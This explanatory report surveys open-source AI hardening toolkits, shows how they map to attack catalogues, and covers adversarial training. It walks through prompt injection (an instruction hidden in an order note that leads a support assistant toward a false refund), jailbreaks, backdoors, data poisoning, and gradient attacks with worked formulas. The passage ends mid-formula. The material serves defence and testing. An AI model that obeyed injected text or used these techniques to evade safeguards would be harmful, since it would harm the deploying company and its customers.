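# Open-source hardening frameworks for AI deployments: what they contain, how they are evaluated and whether they reduce incidents

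## What does it mean to harden an AI system?

Hardening an AI system means changing it so that fewer attacks succeed or successful attacks cause less harm. The term comes from computer security, where it covers routine work such as installing updates, switching off unused services and requiring strong passwords. Companies, universities and volunteer groups now publish free software for similar work on AI systems. A set of these tools is called a toolkit, and a toolkit that comes with guidance on which tool or setting to use at each stage of a system's life is called a hardening framework.

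Security bodies disagree about how much "hardening" covers. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) glossary entry *Hardening* defines it broadly as any process that reduces vulnerabilities and risks, even if some means of attack remain. The same entry cites a narrower definition from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), limited to patching flaws and turning off nonessential services. The *Harden* page from MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, uses the word for measures that make attacks require more resources and that generally come before a system goes live.

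The broad definition of hardening is the useful one for AI, because much of the protection around a language model works while the model is running, and few known defences remove a weakness completely. NIST (2025), in a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, describes many of the defences as empirical, meaning that developers adopt them because they appear to work, without a mathematical guarantee.

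### A support assistant and its five stages

A company that wants software to answer its customers' questions might download an open-weight model, a language model whose developer has published its weights (the billions of numbers that determine what text it produces). The company then fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, in this case customer records. Finally, it makes the model available in a chat window as a support assistant and connects it to the customer database, so that the assistant can look up an order, change a delivery address or issue a refund.

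The model lifecycle in this example has five stages: design and data, training, packaging, deployment and operation. In the first stage, the company decides what the assistant may do, chooses a base model and collects the records. Mistakes at this stage are hard to undo. For example, the model may memorise card numbers left in the records. Google's *Secure AI Development Primer* suggests filtering such details out before training.

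Training adjusts the weights to fit the records. The fine-tuned model also inherits whatever the original developer, or anyone who tampered with the download, put into it. In packaging, the company writes the weights to a file in a standard format and stores it with the settings and code it needs. Nobody can predict a model's behaviour by reading its billions of weights, so Google advises treating a model as a program and checking where it came from. In deployment, the company puts the file on a server with the software that runs it and the database password. During operation, which covers everything afterwards, customers write to the assistant, staff watch the logs, and the company occasionally installs a newer version.

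These stages form a loop. If the company retrains the model on last month's conversations, anyone who chatted with the assistant that month has contributed to its training data.

OpenSSF's *Visualizing Secure MLOps (MLSecOps)*, a white paper on securing the process of building and running machine-learning models, divides the lifecycle more finely. It has nine stages because it treats automated testing, release and retraining separately. It also matches ten common threats to the stages where each is most likely to arise. Supply-chain attacks, which come through the outside data, models and software that a developer relies on, appear at eight of the nine stages. Model theft appears at only two, planning and serving. A company that tests only the finished chat interface will therefore miss several earlier stages where an attacker could have got in.

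### What attackers want and how they get it

The company has more to protect than its database. Its training data contains customers' names, addresses and complaints. The fine-tuned weights cost money to produce and may hold traces of that data. Its prompts include the system prompt (the standing instructions that the company places before every customer's message) and the messages themselves, which can contain anything a customer types. The company also holds credentials, such as the database password and the keys to paid online services. It must also guard against misuse of the actions the assistant can take, which are easy to forget because they are not a file. If an attacker gets the assistant to issue a false refund, the company loses money even though no data was copied.

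Some attacks begin before the company has trained anything. In data poisoning, an attacker controls part of the training data and uses it to change how the finished model behaves. Some publishers distribute large datasets as lists of web addresses, and NIST describes how an attacker can buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. A downloaded model may also carry a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular word or phrase sets off. Researchers whose work NIST reviews found that backdoors can survive both fine-tuning and additional safety training. More simply, an attacker can put program code in a model file, because some file formats allow it, and the code runs on the company's machine when someone loads the model.

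Once the model is in use, an attacker can target it through its inputs. Adversarial examples are inputs altered to make a model misjudge them. For example, a vision model may read an altered stop sign as a speed limit sign. The support assistant would face this problem if it accepted photographs of damaged goods. An attacker can also extract training data by prompting the model until it repeats text it memorised. NIST reports that certain models reveal information such as email addresses at rates above 8%, although a model may attach an address to the wrong person.

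An attacker can steal a model's weights simply by copying a file from a badly protected server. An attacker who cannot reach the file can send the model many queries and use the answers to reconstruct part of it or to train an imitation. The base model in the example is free to everyone, so a thief gains only what fine-tuning on customer records added.

Prompt injection is text placed where a language model will read it, written to make the model follow the attacker's instructions. It works because applications give the model instructions and data as one text. When a customer asks about an order, for example, the company's software joins the system prompt, the relevant database rows and the customer's message before sending them to the model. NIST traces many weaknesses of language-model applications to this lack of separate channels for instructions and data. SQL injection, in which text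 typed into a web form runs as a database command, exploits a similar flaw. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately, but language models have no equally dependable way to keep instructions and data apart.

An attacker can inject the text directly, by typing it into the chat window, or indirectly, by leaving it in something the model will read later. For example, someone could write an instruction into the notes field of an order and wait until a member of staff with wider access asks the assistant to summarise that order. A jailbreak is a related attack, in which a user tries to get a model to produce content that its developer has restricted. Some leaks need hardly any skill. NIST notes that a user may obtain database rows in full just by asking, if the application gives those rows to the model to summarise. One response is to design the application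 on the assumption that the model will produce malicious output whenever attackers can reach it, and to limit what that output can do.

Attackers can also break into the ordinary software around the model. Garrity (2026), in *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, counted 28 flaws in AI products, many of them open source, that had new evidence of exploitation in the first half of 2026. Attackers used two flaws in LangFlow, a tool for building AI applications, to gain access to servers, collect credentials, install cryptocurrency miners and try to move on to other machines. Using a language model that resisted every prompt injection would not have prevented these attacks.

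MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) is a public catalogue that groups methods of attacking AI systems by 16 attacker aims, called tactics, such as gaining initial access or stealing data. Expel's *What is MITRE ATLAS?* counted 101 main techniques in August 2026. Each technique's maturity is labelled "feasible" if researchers have shown it can work, "demonstrated" if security testers have made it work on a realistic system, or "realized" if attackers have used it in a real attack.

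### Tools, guidance and what "open source" promises

People use the word "hardening" for very different products. Moyle (2024), in *The Bleeding Edge*, recommended free resources for hardening AI, including two rankings of common threats, a program that checks model files for unsafe code, a detector for prompt injection and a collection of attacks for testing models. All of them may help the company with the support assistant.

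A library is code that programmers build into their own software. The company's engineers might call one from their training script to generate manipulated images and test the model on them. A scanner is a complete program that sends many test attacks to a language model and reports how many succeeded. Running it doesn't make the assistant any less vulnerable, so any benefit depends on what the engineers do with the results. A model-file scanner looks for harmful code inside the stored file, without sending the model any input. A guardrail is a filter that checks a live system's inputs, outputs or actions and blocks some of them, such as a refund above a set amount.

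A guidance document tells an operator what to do, such as giving the assistant its own database account with few permissions. It contains no software and has an effect only if somebody follows it. A hardening framework combines tools and guidance, so that the company knows to check the model file before loading it and to run the scanner before opening the chat window to customers. Many products with "framework" in their names, however, are single libraries or scanners.

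Open-source software comes with a licence that lets anyone inspect, modify and share it without paying a fee. Inspection matters for security tools because they handle sensitive material. The company can check, for example, that a guardrail does not send customers' messages to a third party. It can also modify the code to add a test for its own refund function. Moyle points out that a team can install a free tool without waiting for a budget cycle, use it as a stopgap while comparing commercial products, and drop it later without having wasted money.

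Software under widely used open-source licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 is supplied "as is", with no warranty or guarantee of support. If a scanner misses a flaw that an attacker later uses, the company generally has no claim against the scanner's developers. Staff still have to install the tool, interpret its results and keep it up to date. Attackers can also download the same guardrail and practise against it.

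Some tools have public code but carry licences that restrict commercial use, so they are not open source by the usual definition. A business that adopts one may need to buy a separate licence. The term "open-weight" is looser still, and means that people can download a model's weights but may not get the training data or an unrestricted right to use the model.

### Vulnerabilities and incidents

NIST's glossary defines a *vulnerability* as a weakness that someone could exploit. A vulnerability may sit in a system for years without consequence. IEEE's *Vulnerability* page explains that harm also requires an attacker who can use the weakness and a path to reach it. An incident is an event in which a system's security failed and harm or exposure followed.

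Two events from 2026 show the difference between a vulnerability and an incident. *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?* (Heaton, 2026) describes how the security researcher Inti De Ceukelaire tested customer-service chatbots and found vulnerabilities that let him trick some of them into sending phishing emails from the company's own address. He earned more than $50,000 in bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay for reports of flaws. *Are Chatbots A Backdoor To The Next Big Hack?* (Madgula, 2026) describes an incident in June, when attackers took over a number of high-profile Instagram accounts through Meta's AI support assistant. Meta's assistant was much the same kind of system as the chatbots De Ceukelaire tested, a support assistant that could act on customers' accounts.

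The third event is harder to classify. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) reported in October that a storage area belonging to the AI service 302.ai had exposed 17.6 million files, including more than 144,000 chat logs containing personal information. Nobody confirmed that a malicious outsider had opened the files. The exposure alone makes it an incident, but a count limited to proven misuse would exclude it. Several of the definitions in NIST's *Computer Security Incident* entry include potential or imminent harm, so counts based on them would be wider. Two organisations can therefore report different numbers of incidents for the same year.

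Most vulnerabilities never lead to an incident. Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* found evidence that attackers had exploited about 6% of published software vulnerabilities. Garrity found 495 newly exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026, about 1.4 for every 100 published in the same period. That ratio is lower partly because it covers six months of new evidence, while Cyentia's covers the whole record, and attackers often start exploiting a flaw months or years after its publication.

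Even confirmed exploitation does not always mean that somebody was harmed. Some of Garrity's evidence, including evidence for 10 of the 28 flaws in AI products, comes from vulnerable machines that the security company VulnCheck runs to observe attackers. The figures also leave out break-ins that nobody detects or reports.

All this makes it hard to estimate from a tool's results how many incidents it prevented. If the company repaired 100 flaws picked at random from the published record, Cyentia's rate suggests that attackers have been seen using about six of them against any target. The other 94 repairs might still be worth making, but the number of repairs is a poor measure of how many break-ins the company avoided.

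## What do the published toolkits contain?

Several organisations have put together collections of security tools, so the company with the support assistant doesn't have to choose its tools one at a time. Some collections are software and others are mostly advice. The same few programs appear in more than one collection, so a company that adopts a second may gain less than it expects.

### BlackIce: 14 testing tools in one container

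In October 2025, the data and AI software company Databricks released BlackIce, a toolkit for red teaming, which means attacking a system on its owner's behalf to find its weaknesses. Kaplan, Warnecke and Archibald (2025) write in *BLACKICE* that they took the idea from Kali Linux, a version of the Linux operating system that comes with security-testing tools installed.

AI testing tools are awkward to install together because each depends on third-party libraries, often in specific versions. Two tools that need different versions of the same library cannot share a Python environment. A tester can give each tool its own environment, but then has to repeat the setup for every tool and cannot easily combine them. Online notebooks, which many data scientists use to write and run code, usually allow only one environment at a time.

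BlackIce avoids this problem by packaging its 14 tools in a container image, a file that holds programs together with the libraries and settings they need. The tester starts the container and can run every tool from one command line. The image also fixes each tool's version, so two teams with the same image run the same software, although the model's answers may vary between runs.

Kaplan and colleagues sort BlackIce's tools into eight static and six dynamic ones. Testers run a static tool by typing a command, while a dynamic tool also lets them write new attacks in Python. BlackIce keeps each static tool in its own environment inside the container. The team designed the dynamic tools to share one environment, but ART, CleverHans and EasyEdit depend on older libraries that clash with the newer language-model tools, so the team isolated those three as well. A tester using ART and Microsoft's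 PyRIT in the same script still runs into the library conflict.

Most of the 14 tools attack a model or grade its answers. Garak, Promptfoo and several others send test prompts to language models. CyberSecEval, from Meta, checks whether a model will write unsafe code or malware. ART and CleverHans produce adversarial examples, and Fickling looks for malicious code in pickle files, a common Python format for storing models. The Evaluation Harness runs more than 60 academic benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics and reading comprehension. It is not a security tool, but a team could use it to check that a security fix has not worsened the model's performance.

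Databricks matched six capabilities of the toolkit to MITRE's ATLAS catalogue of attacks:

- direct prompt injection and jailbreaks
- indirect prompt injection
- data leakage
- hallucination (false statements that a model presents as fact)
- adversarial examples
- unsafe model files and other supply-chain problems

The six capabilities correspond to only nine ATLAS techniques, although Kaplan and colleagues call this coverage comprehensive. Expel later counted 101 techniques in ATLAS. Many of the remaining techniques, such as stealing credentials, target the systems around a model, so a tool that only sends prompts would not test for them. The comparison also omits data poisoning, although ART can simulate it. A match with ATLAS shows only that BlackIce has a tool for trying the technique, not how reliably the tool finds a weakness.

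BlackIce contains no encryption library or guardrail. ART can help strengthen a model during training, but otherwise nearly all of the toolkit is for testing. The company could use it before launch to discover that the assistant reveals its system prompt, but would need something else to fix the problem.

### OpenSSF's guide to the whole pipeline

OpenSSF published its white paper on securing machine learning in August 2025. The telecoms company Ericsson donated the original text, and security researchers at Dell helped extend it. For each of its nine stages, the paper lists the likely threats, the security controls and some open-source tools that could help, but it includes no software of its own. OpenSSF says the listed tools are examples and may not be the best available.

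The threats come from a 2023 list by OWASP, a non-profit best known for ranking common security flaws in web applications. A transfer-learning attack hides a backdoor in a model that other people will fine-tune, while model poisoning tampers directly with a model's weights or training code. Model skewing feeds a system misleading data so that its behaviour drifts with each retraining. Model inversion reconstructs training data from a model's answers, and membership inference reveals whether a particular person's record was in that data. An output-integrity attack corrupts the results or overloads the service.

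| Stage | Likely threats | Main controls | Some of the tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and design | All ten on the OWASP list | Threat modelling, secure design patterns | Threat Dragon, CycloneDX, Syft |
| Data engineering | Data poisoning, supply-chain attack, model skewing | Data validation, version records, anomaly detection | Great Expectations, Deequ, ARX |
| Experimentation | Supply-chain attack, transfer-learning attack, model poisoning | Model version control, detection of poisoned data | MLflow, ART, NB Defense |
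| Pipeline development and testing | Data poisoning, supply-chain attack, model poisoning | Reproducible pipelines, validation of files | Giskard, AFL++, MLRun |
| Automated testing (continuous integration) | Supply-chain attack | Code analysis, checks on outside libraries | ModelScan, Grype, Dependency-Track |
| Automated release (continuous deployment) | Supply-chain attack, model poisoning | Model-file checks, secure release process | Sigstore, Argo CD, Bandit |
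| Automated retraining (continuous training) | Data poisoning, supply-chain attack, model skewing, model poisoning | Repeated data validation, drift detection | WhyLogs, TensorFlow Privacy, Evidently |
| Model serving | Input manipulation, model inversion, membership inference, model theft, supply-chain attack, output-integrity attack | Input validation, access control, output filtering, watermarking | LLM Guard, Garak, Foolbox |
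| Monitoring | Input manipulation, data poisoning, model skewing, output-integrity attack | Drift and anomaly detection, alerts | Evidently, WhyLogs |

OpenSSF's own projects appear throughout the paper. Sigstore lets a developer sign a model, although OpenSSF points out that a signature helps only if somebody verifies it. SLSA, a set of levels for recording how software was built, appears at all nine stages, which makes the coverage look more even than it is. A record of how a model was built helps an investigator trace a problem but does not stop a customer from typing a prompt injection.

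The model-serving list also offers less protection than it appears to, because LLM Guard is the only tool on it whose main job is to filter live traffic. Garak, Foolbox and TextAttack are testing tools. Only three BlackIce tools (ART, Garak and Giskard) appear in the white paper, so the two collections complement each other fairly well.

OpenSSF itself identifies several gaps in the tools:

- **Design.** There is little design software made for machine learning. A team using general tools may forget to plan a check on a downloaded model, and a backdoor could then survive all the way to the live system.
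- **Code analysis.** Ordinary code scanners can spot a dangerous command or file permission but may miss an unsafe way of storing a model.
- **Outside components.** Dependency-Check and Dependency-Track find known flaws in software libraries. They do not examine model weights, establish where training data came from or test resistance to adversarial examples.
- **Retraining.** SAMM, OWASP's model for assessing a company's security practices, does not cover the risks of repeated retraining or of a model in live use.

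OpenSSF also writes that CycloneDX, a format for listing a program's components, does not yet cover important parts of machine-learning pipelines. But the description of CycloneDX in the paper's reference list includes a bill of materials for AI, so the gap may be smaller than OpenSSF says.

Good tools can still miss an attack on the process that handles the data. In one of OpenSSF's examples, a company trains a model on equal amounts of data from two sources, one more trustworthy than the other. An insider edits a settings file so that 70% of the data comes from the less trustworthy source. Each record is acceptable on its own, so the usual data checks may not detect the change.

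OpenSSF's paper has two more gaps. It recommends encrypting data and models, including homomorphic encryption for models in use, but lists no library for computing on encrypted data. It also leaves prompt injection out of its ten threats because it concentrates on older kinds of machine learning, such as spam filters and recommendation systems. The paper does recommend Garak for testing language models against prompt injection, but a company that planned its defences from the threat table alone would miss prompt injection, the attack most likely to affect its support assistant.

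### Purple Llama and AIDEFEND

Meta started Purple Llama in December 2023 to combine testing with live protection. CyberSecEval, which is also in BlackIce, provides the tests. For protection, Llama Guard, a language model, classifies prompts and answers as safe or unsafe. Prompt Guard, a smaller model, checks for injections and jailbreaks, and Code Shield checks the code that a model writes. In 2025 Meta added LlamaFirewall, which runs several of these checks around an AI agent (a model that can use tools and take a series of actions).

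For the support assistant, Purple Llama would supply the live filters that BlackIce lacks, but it would do little to check the customer records or the downloaded model file. Meta releases the weights of its guard models under its own Llama licence, so the company deploying the assistant would need to read the conditions before treating the whole collection as open source.

AIDEFEND, a free knowledge base by the security specialist Edward Lee, organises defences under the same seven headings as D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defensive measures: model (mapping a system and what it contains), harden, detect, isolate, deceive, evict and restore. Hardening in MITRE's narrow sense is only one of the seven. The entries include implementation advice and suggest tools, but the company would have to install and configure them itself. AIDEFEND is most useful for questions that a testing toolkit doesn't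 cover, such as how to remove an intruder and restore a system afterwards.

### The Open Secure AI Alliance

The newest and least finished collection is that of the Open Secure AI Alliance, which the chip company NVIDIA launched on 27 July 2026 to develop and share open security technology for AI. The group had more than 120 member organisations by 4 August. On 2 September it moved to the Linux Foundation, the non-profit that also hosts OpenSSF. Microsoft, Hugging Face and Mistral are members, but OpenAI and Anthropic are not, according to The Stack's *Nvidia moves open security alliance to Linux Foundation*.

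The alliance wants to protect the whole of an AI agent, including the software that carries out the model's requests. The Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* divides this "agent stack" into seven layers:

1. **Model and inference:** the model that produces text and predictions.
2. **Agent and context:** planning, memory and the choice of tools.
3. **Guest harness:** the software that organises the work and requests an action.
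4. **Policy, identity and governance:** rules, budgets and approvals.
5. **Enforcement:** a check at the affected system that allows, narrows or blocks the action.
6. **Containment and recovery:** ways to isolate the agent, remove its access and undo changes.
7. **Trusted foundation:** hardware identity, protected keys and evidence of what happened.

The design does not depend on the model recognising a prompt injection. Suppose an attacker hides an instruction in an order note and the support assistant tries to issue a large refund. The first three layers may have failed to stop the attack by the time the harness sends the request. The policy layer can still detect that the refund exceeds the assistant's budget, and the enforcement layer can block it at the payment system. If the refund goes through anyway, staff can use the containment layer to cut off the assistant's access.

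So far, though, the stack is mostly a plan that members fit their own products into. In September 2026 the alliance's website listed one current proposal, a draft scheme for sharing reports of AI incidents, and no software released by the alliance itself. When the alliance launched, Borisov described it in *NVIDIA and Linux Foundation Form Open Secure AI Alliance* as a new initiative rather than a complete software platform.

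Individual alliance members have released a lot of software. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* announced NOOA, a research framework, available on GitHub, for making agents easier to test and audit. NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* lists many more open-source tools, including NeMo Guardrails, Amazon's Cedar for setting an agent's permissions and Microsoft's RAMPART, which turns past incidents and test findings into repeatable tests. Some of this software is older than the alliance. Garak and PyRIT, for example, were already in BlackIce nine months before the alliance launched.

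Other contributions are planned or still in development. Okta is developing examples of how to manage an agent's identity and access, LangChain is adding ways for agents to recover from failures, and SpaceXAI plans to release the weights of its Grok models. NVIDIA also lists Wiz's Atlas, a system that searches for software flaws, but does not state that it is open source.

Many of the tools on the list use AI to protect ordinary software. Capital One's VulnHunter and Visa's testing harness, for example, look for flaws in code. They could help find flaws like those in LangFlow, but they would not make the assistant's model harder to trick. In November 2026, the Linux Foundation's *OpenSSF Welcomes New Members and Expands AI Security Resources* also announced a guide to using AI to find and fix vulnerabilities.

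The alliance's most distinctive contribution may be in monitoring, where OpenSSF mainly lists tools that detect statistical changes in data. Uber has released key parts of ADR, which reconstructs what an agent did, from the prompt through its reasoning and tool use to the result. NVIDIA reports that ADR handles more than 200,000 agent sessions a day on 30,000 devices. These figures are good evidence that the software copes with heavy use, but they don't measure how many attacks it catches.

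### Where the collections overlap and where they are thin

Together, the five collections offer many ways to test a finished model and check its files, but much less for protecting privacy during training. For encryption, they offer advice but no specialised library. In the table below, "white paper" means OpenSSF's guide. "Thin" marks a cell with only one relevant tool or only advice, and a dash means that no collection has a tool chiefly for that purpose. Some dashes don't indicate a shortcoming, since a guardrail has nothing to filter before a system is running.

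| Component | Design and data | Training | Packaging | Deployment | Operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack and testing tools | – | BlackIce, white paper | White paper | BlackIce, white paper, Purple Llama, alliance members | Thin: alliance members (RAMPART) |
| Data checks and privacy tools | White paper, alliance members | Thin: white paper (TensorFlow Privacy) | – | – | White paper |
| Model-file and supply-chain checks | White paper | White paper | BlackIce, white paper, alliance members | White paper | Thin: white paper (mainly signatures) |
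| Libraries for computing on encrypted data | – | – | – | – | Thin: white paper (advice only) |
| Guardrails and permission limits | – | – | – | Alliance members | White paper, Purple Llama, alliance members |
| Monitoring and recovery tools | – | – | – | – | White paper, alliance members |
| Written guidance | White paper, AIDEFEND | White paper, AIDEFEND | White paper, AIDEFEND | White paper, AIDEFEND | White paper, AIDEFEND |

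## How do toolkits test and strengthen a model during training?

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) is the broadest of the collected tools for the training stage. IBM developed this Python library and later donated it to the Linux Foundation, according to *Attacks and Faults Injection in Self-Driving Agents on the Carla Simulator* (2022). ART is mainly for classifiers, models that sort inputs into fixed categories. The company with the support assistant might train one to sort customers' photographs of goods into "damaged" and "undamaged" before the assistant approves a refund.

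*Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018) describes how ART wraps each model in a standard interface, so that a tester can run the same attack on models built with different software. ART supports decision trees and other conventional models as well as neural networks. CleverHans and Foolbox are similar libraries, but *Machine Learning in Python* (2020) noted that they offered only attacks at the time, while ART also had defences and covered poisoning and model extraction.

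ART's latest version dates from July 2025, according to pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* page. One of that version's components loads model files in a way that can run code hidden inside them. Releasealert.dev's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox* page lists the flaw's severity as 9.8 out of 10.

### How an attacker flips a label

Suppose a customer wants a refund for an undamaged kettle. In an evasion attack, the customer would alter the photograph slightly so that the classifier labels it "damaged". Someone who has the model's weights can calculate which alterations to make using the loss, L, which measures how wrong the model's answer is. The gradient of the loss, ∇L, has one entry for each number in the input, giving the rate at which the loss changes as that number increases.

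The fast gradient sign method needs only the signs of those entries:

x' = x + ε·sign(∇L)

Here x is the original input, x' is the altered one and ε is the amount by which the attacker changes each number.

For example, a linear classifier with two inputs and weights (2, −1) labels an input "undamaged" if its score is positive and "damaged" if it is negative. The input (0.3, 0.4) scores 2 × 0.3 − 1 × 0.4 = 0.2, so it is labeled "undamaged". To lower the score, an attacker decreases the first number, because its weight is positive, and increases the second, because its weight is negative. Changing each number by ε = 0.1 gives (0.2, 0.5), which scores 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, so the label changes to "damaged".

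The attack moved the score by 0.3, which is ε multiplied by the sum of the weights' sizes. That sum can be large for an image, because even a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers. If every weight had a size of only 0.01, changing each number by 8/255 (about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1) would still move the score by almost 1. A person would probably not notice the change to the picture.

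For a linear classifier, one step is the best possible attack of a given size. The gradient of a neural network changes as the input changes, so a stronger attack takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. Projected gradient descent (PGD) does this by repeating:

δₜ = proj(δₜ₋₁ + α·sign(∇L(x + δₜ₋₁)))

Here δ is the total change so far, α is the step size, and "proj" clips each entry of δ to between −ε and ε.

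An attacker without the weights can train a substitute model, find images that fool it and try them on the real model. Nicolae and colleagues note that such adversarial examples often transfer between models. ART also has attacks such as ZOO, which estimates the gradient from the real model's outputs.

### Adversarial training and its price

The most widely studied defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack the model while training it and teach it the correct labels for the attacked inputs. As a formula, they look for the weights θ that achieve:

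min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

The inner maximum is the attack, which is the change δ, no larger than ε, that gives the model f the highest loss on an input x with the correct label y. The outer minimum is ordinary training, which adjusts the weights to reduce that worst-case loss. Computing the exact maximum for a large network is impractical, so developers approximate it with an attack such as PGD.

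The quality of the defence depends on the attack used in training. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reports a case study on spam classifiers. In all 16 runs, adversarial training cut the success rate of GCG, an attack that uses gradients to search for text that fools a model, to 10% or less. Accuracy on ordinary messages stayed within two points of its starting value. Training on a weaker attack that uses random text did not bring GCG's success rate below 15–35%.

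In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) calculate that running the usual ten-step attack makes each training step take nine times as much computing. Their best model, which sorts tiny pictures into only ten classes, such as cats and ships, needed 300 million synthetic images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train.

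That model ranked first in April 2026 on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny pictures, it correctly labels 93.68% of unaltered images and 73.71% of attacked ones. An adversarially trained model from 2018 scores 87.14% and 44.04%, and the leaderboard's ordinary model scores 94.78% and 0.0%.

The top model appears to have given up only about one percentage point of accuracy, but this comparison is too kind to it. It is much larger than the ordinary model and had far more training data. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 robust models from RobustBench with several kinds of ordinary model, including ones of the same or a similar design. The average results were:

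| Dataset and limit on the attack | Robust models | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy on attacked images | Accuracy lost against an ordinary model of similar design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, each number changes by up to 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 7.59 points |
| CIFAR-10, total change up to 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | 3.50 points |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), up to 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 17.47 points |
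| ImageNet (1,000 classes), up to 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 8.52 points |

About half of the matches use a closely related design because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. With exact matches only, the loss on CIFAR-100 falls to 13.96 points, which is still large for a company whose customers mostly send unaltered photographs.

More computing is unlikely to solve the problem. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) found in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* that extra computing improves robustness less than it improves ordinary accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues predict that accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%. People scored about the same in their small test, because roughly a tenth of the attacked images no longer matched their original labels. They estimate that reaching human accuracy with existing methods would take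 about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors.

Training against small pixel changes also gives limited protection against other changes. Rotating or shifting a picture can fool leading models, according to *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025). *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the field, describes a test of 16 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths. Each model's worst-case accuracy was below random guessing. Adversarial training also would not prevent the customer with the kettle from sending a photograph of somebody else's broken one.

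### Why weak tests made early defences look strong

A large share of the early alternatives to adversarial training failed under proper testing. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a single machine-learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which deprive an attack of a useful gradient without making the model much harder to fool. The paper's attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partly.

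Suppose a developer adds a step that rounds every pixel value before the classifier receives the picture. A tiny change to a pixel usually makes no difference after rounding, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. The attack fails, and the developer concludes that the model is robust. Athalye and colleagues got around such steps by running the picture through the defence as normal, then calculating the gradient as if the step had left the picture unchanged. This approximate gradient is good enough to guide the attack. For defences that alter the picture at random, they averaged the gradient over many random alterations.

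ART's first major version includes several of the methods that Athalye and colleagues broke. Thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel value with a series of coarse on-off values, left the model with 0% accuracy under attack when used on its own. Accuracy was 9% with PixelDefend, which tries to restore an altered picture to a more natural one, and 47% with PGD adversarial training. Inclusion in the library is therefore not a recommendation, although researchers may want old defences for comparison.

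A team that uses ART can check for signs that its test is too weak. A one-step attack should not beat a many-step attack, and an attack without access to the model's weights should not beat one with access. With no limit on ε, an attack should succeed every time, since it could replace the entire picture.

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, made it harder to run a weak test by accident. It runs four attacks, including improved versions of PGD and one that needs no gradient, and the tester doesn't have to choose their settings. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) made AutoAttack the standard test for its leaderboard and reports that it found lower robustness than the original publications did in almost every case. Four published defences on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard now score below 2%.

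Even a standard attack suite can overestimate the robustness of a defence it doesn't suit, so RobustBench also accepts results from adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. The MeanSparse method has the highest AutoAttack score on the list, 75.28%, but it scores 73.10% under an adaptive attack, which puts it in second place. Another model drops from 71.28% to 64.20%. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that overestimates are still a problem for defences that combine several models.

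The standard test may also be too harsh. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) found that simple programs can detect AutoAttack's altered images almost perfectly at the usual limit of 8/255, so a system that checked for them would block most such attacks. This is a fair point about attackers who use AutoAttack unchanged, but a weaker one about attackers who know about the detector. Athalye and colleagues tested nine methods, including one designed to detect attacks, and reduced that method's accuracy to 5%.

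### Poisoned data, copied models and membership

An attacker who can contribute training data doesn't need to alter pictures so carefully. For example, someone could submit photographs of undamaged goods with a small yellow sticker in the corner and get the company to label them "damaged". The classifier may then learn to treat the sticker as a sign of damage. The company can use ART to simulate this attack on its own data.

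ART also includes activation clustering, a method for finding poisoned examples. The tester runs the training pictures through the trained network and records the activations, the numbers that the network calculates on the way to its answer. The program then groups the pictures in each class by those numbers. Real damage and yellow stickers tend to produce different activations, so the poisoned pictures may form a separate group, which staff can inspect and remove.

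IBM Research's *The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v0.3.0* reports good results for this method against known backdoor attacks, but how well it works against new ones remains uncertain. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of poisoning research, found that the toolbox had more poisoning attacks and defences than any other library. The survey also cites a comparison in which the success of many attacks depended heavily on the experimental setting. A team should therefore test with its own data and model rather than rely on a published success rate.

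The team can test for model extraction by sending the classifier many pictures, training a copy on its answers and measuring how often the two agree on new pictures. It can then repeat the test with fewer queries, or with the model's confidence left out of the answers, to see whether those limits make copying harder. An attacker can also use a good copy for evasion, preparing altered pictures on it without alerting the company.

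Membership inference can do harm even if it reveals only that a record was in the training data. For instance, if a company trained a model only on customers it suspected of fraud, learning that someone's record was included would reveal that suspicion. The attack works because models are often more confident about examples they have trained on. In a basic test, the team takes equal numbers of training records and new records and guesses that the records the model answers most confidently came from the training data. Random guessing would be right half the time, so accuracy well above 50% indicates a leak. Trusted-AI's *Releases* page lists further membership tests added in version 1.17, including some for an attacker who does not know the records' true labels.

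A result near 50% shows only that this attack failed, and a better one might succeed. Differential privacy can provide a guarantee that holds regardless of the attack.

### Training with differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the trained model. Imagine training once with a customer's record and once without it. The method ensures that, for every set S of possible results:

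P(training with the record gives a result in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training without it gives a result in S) + δ

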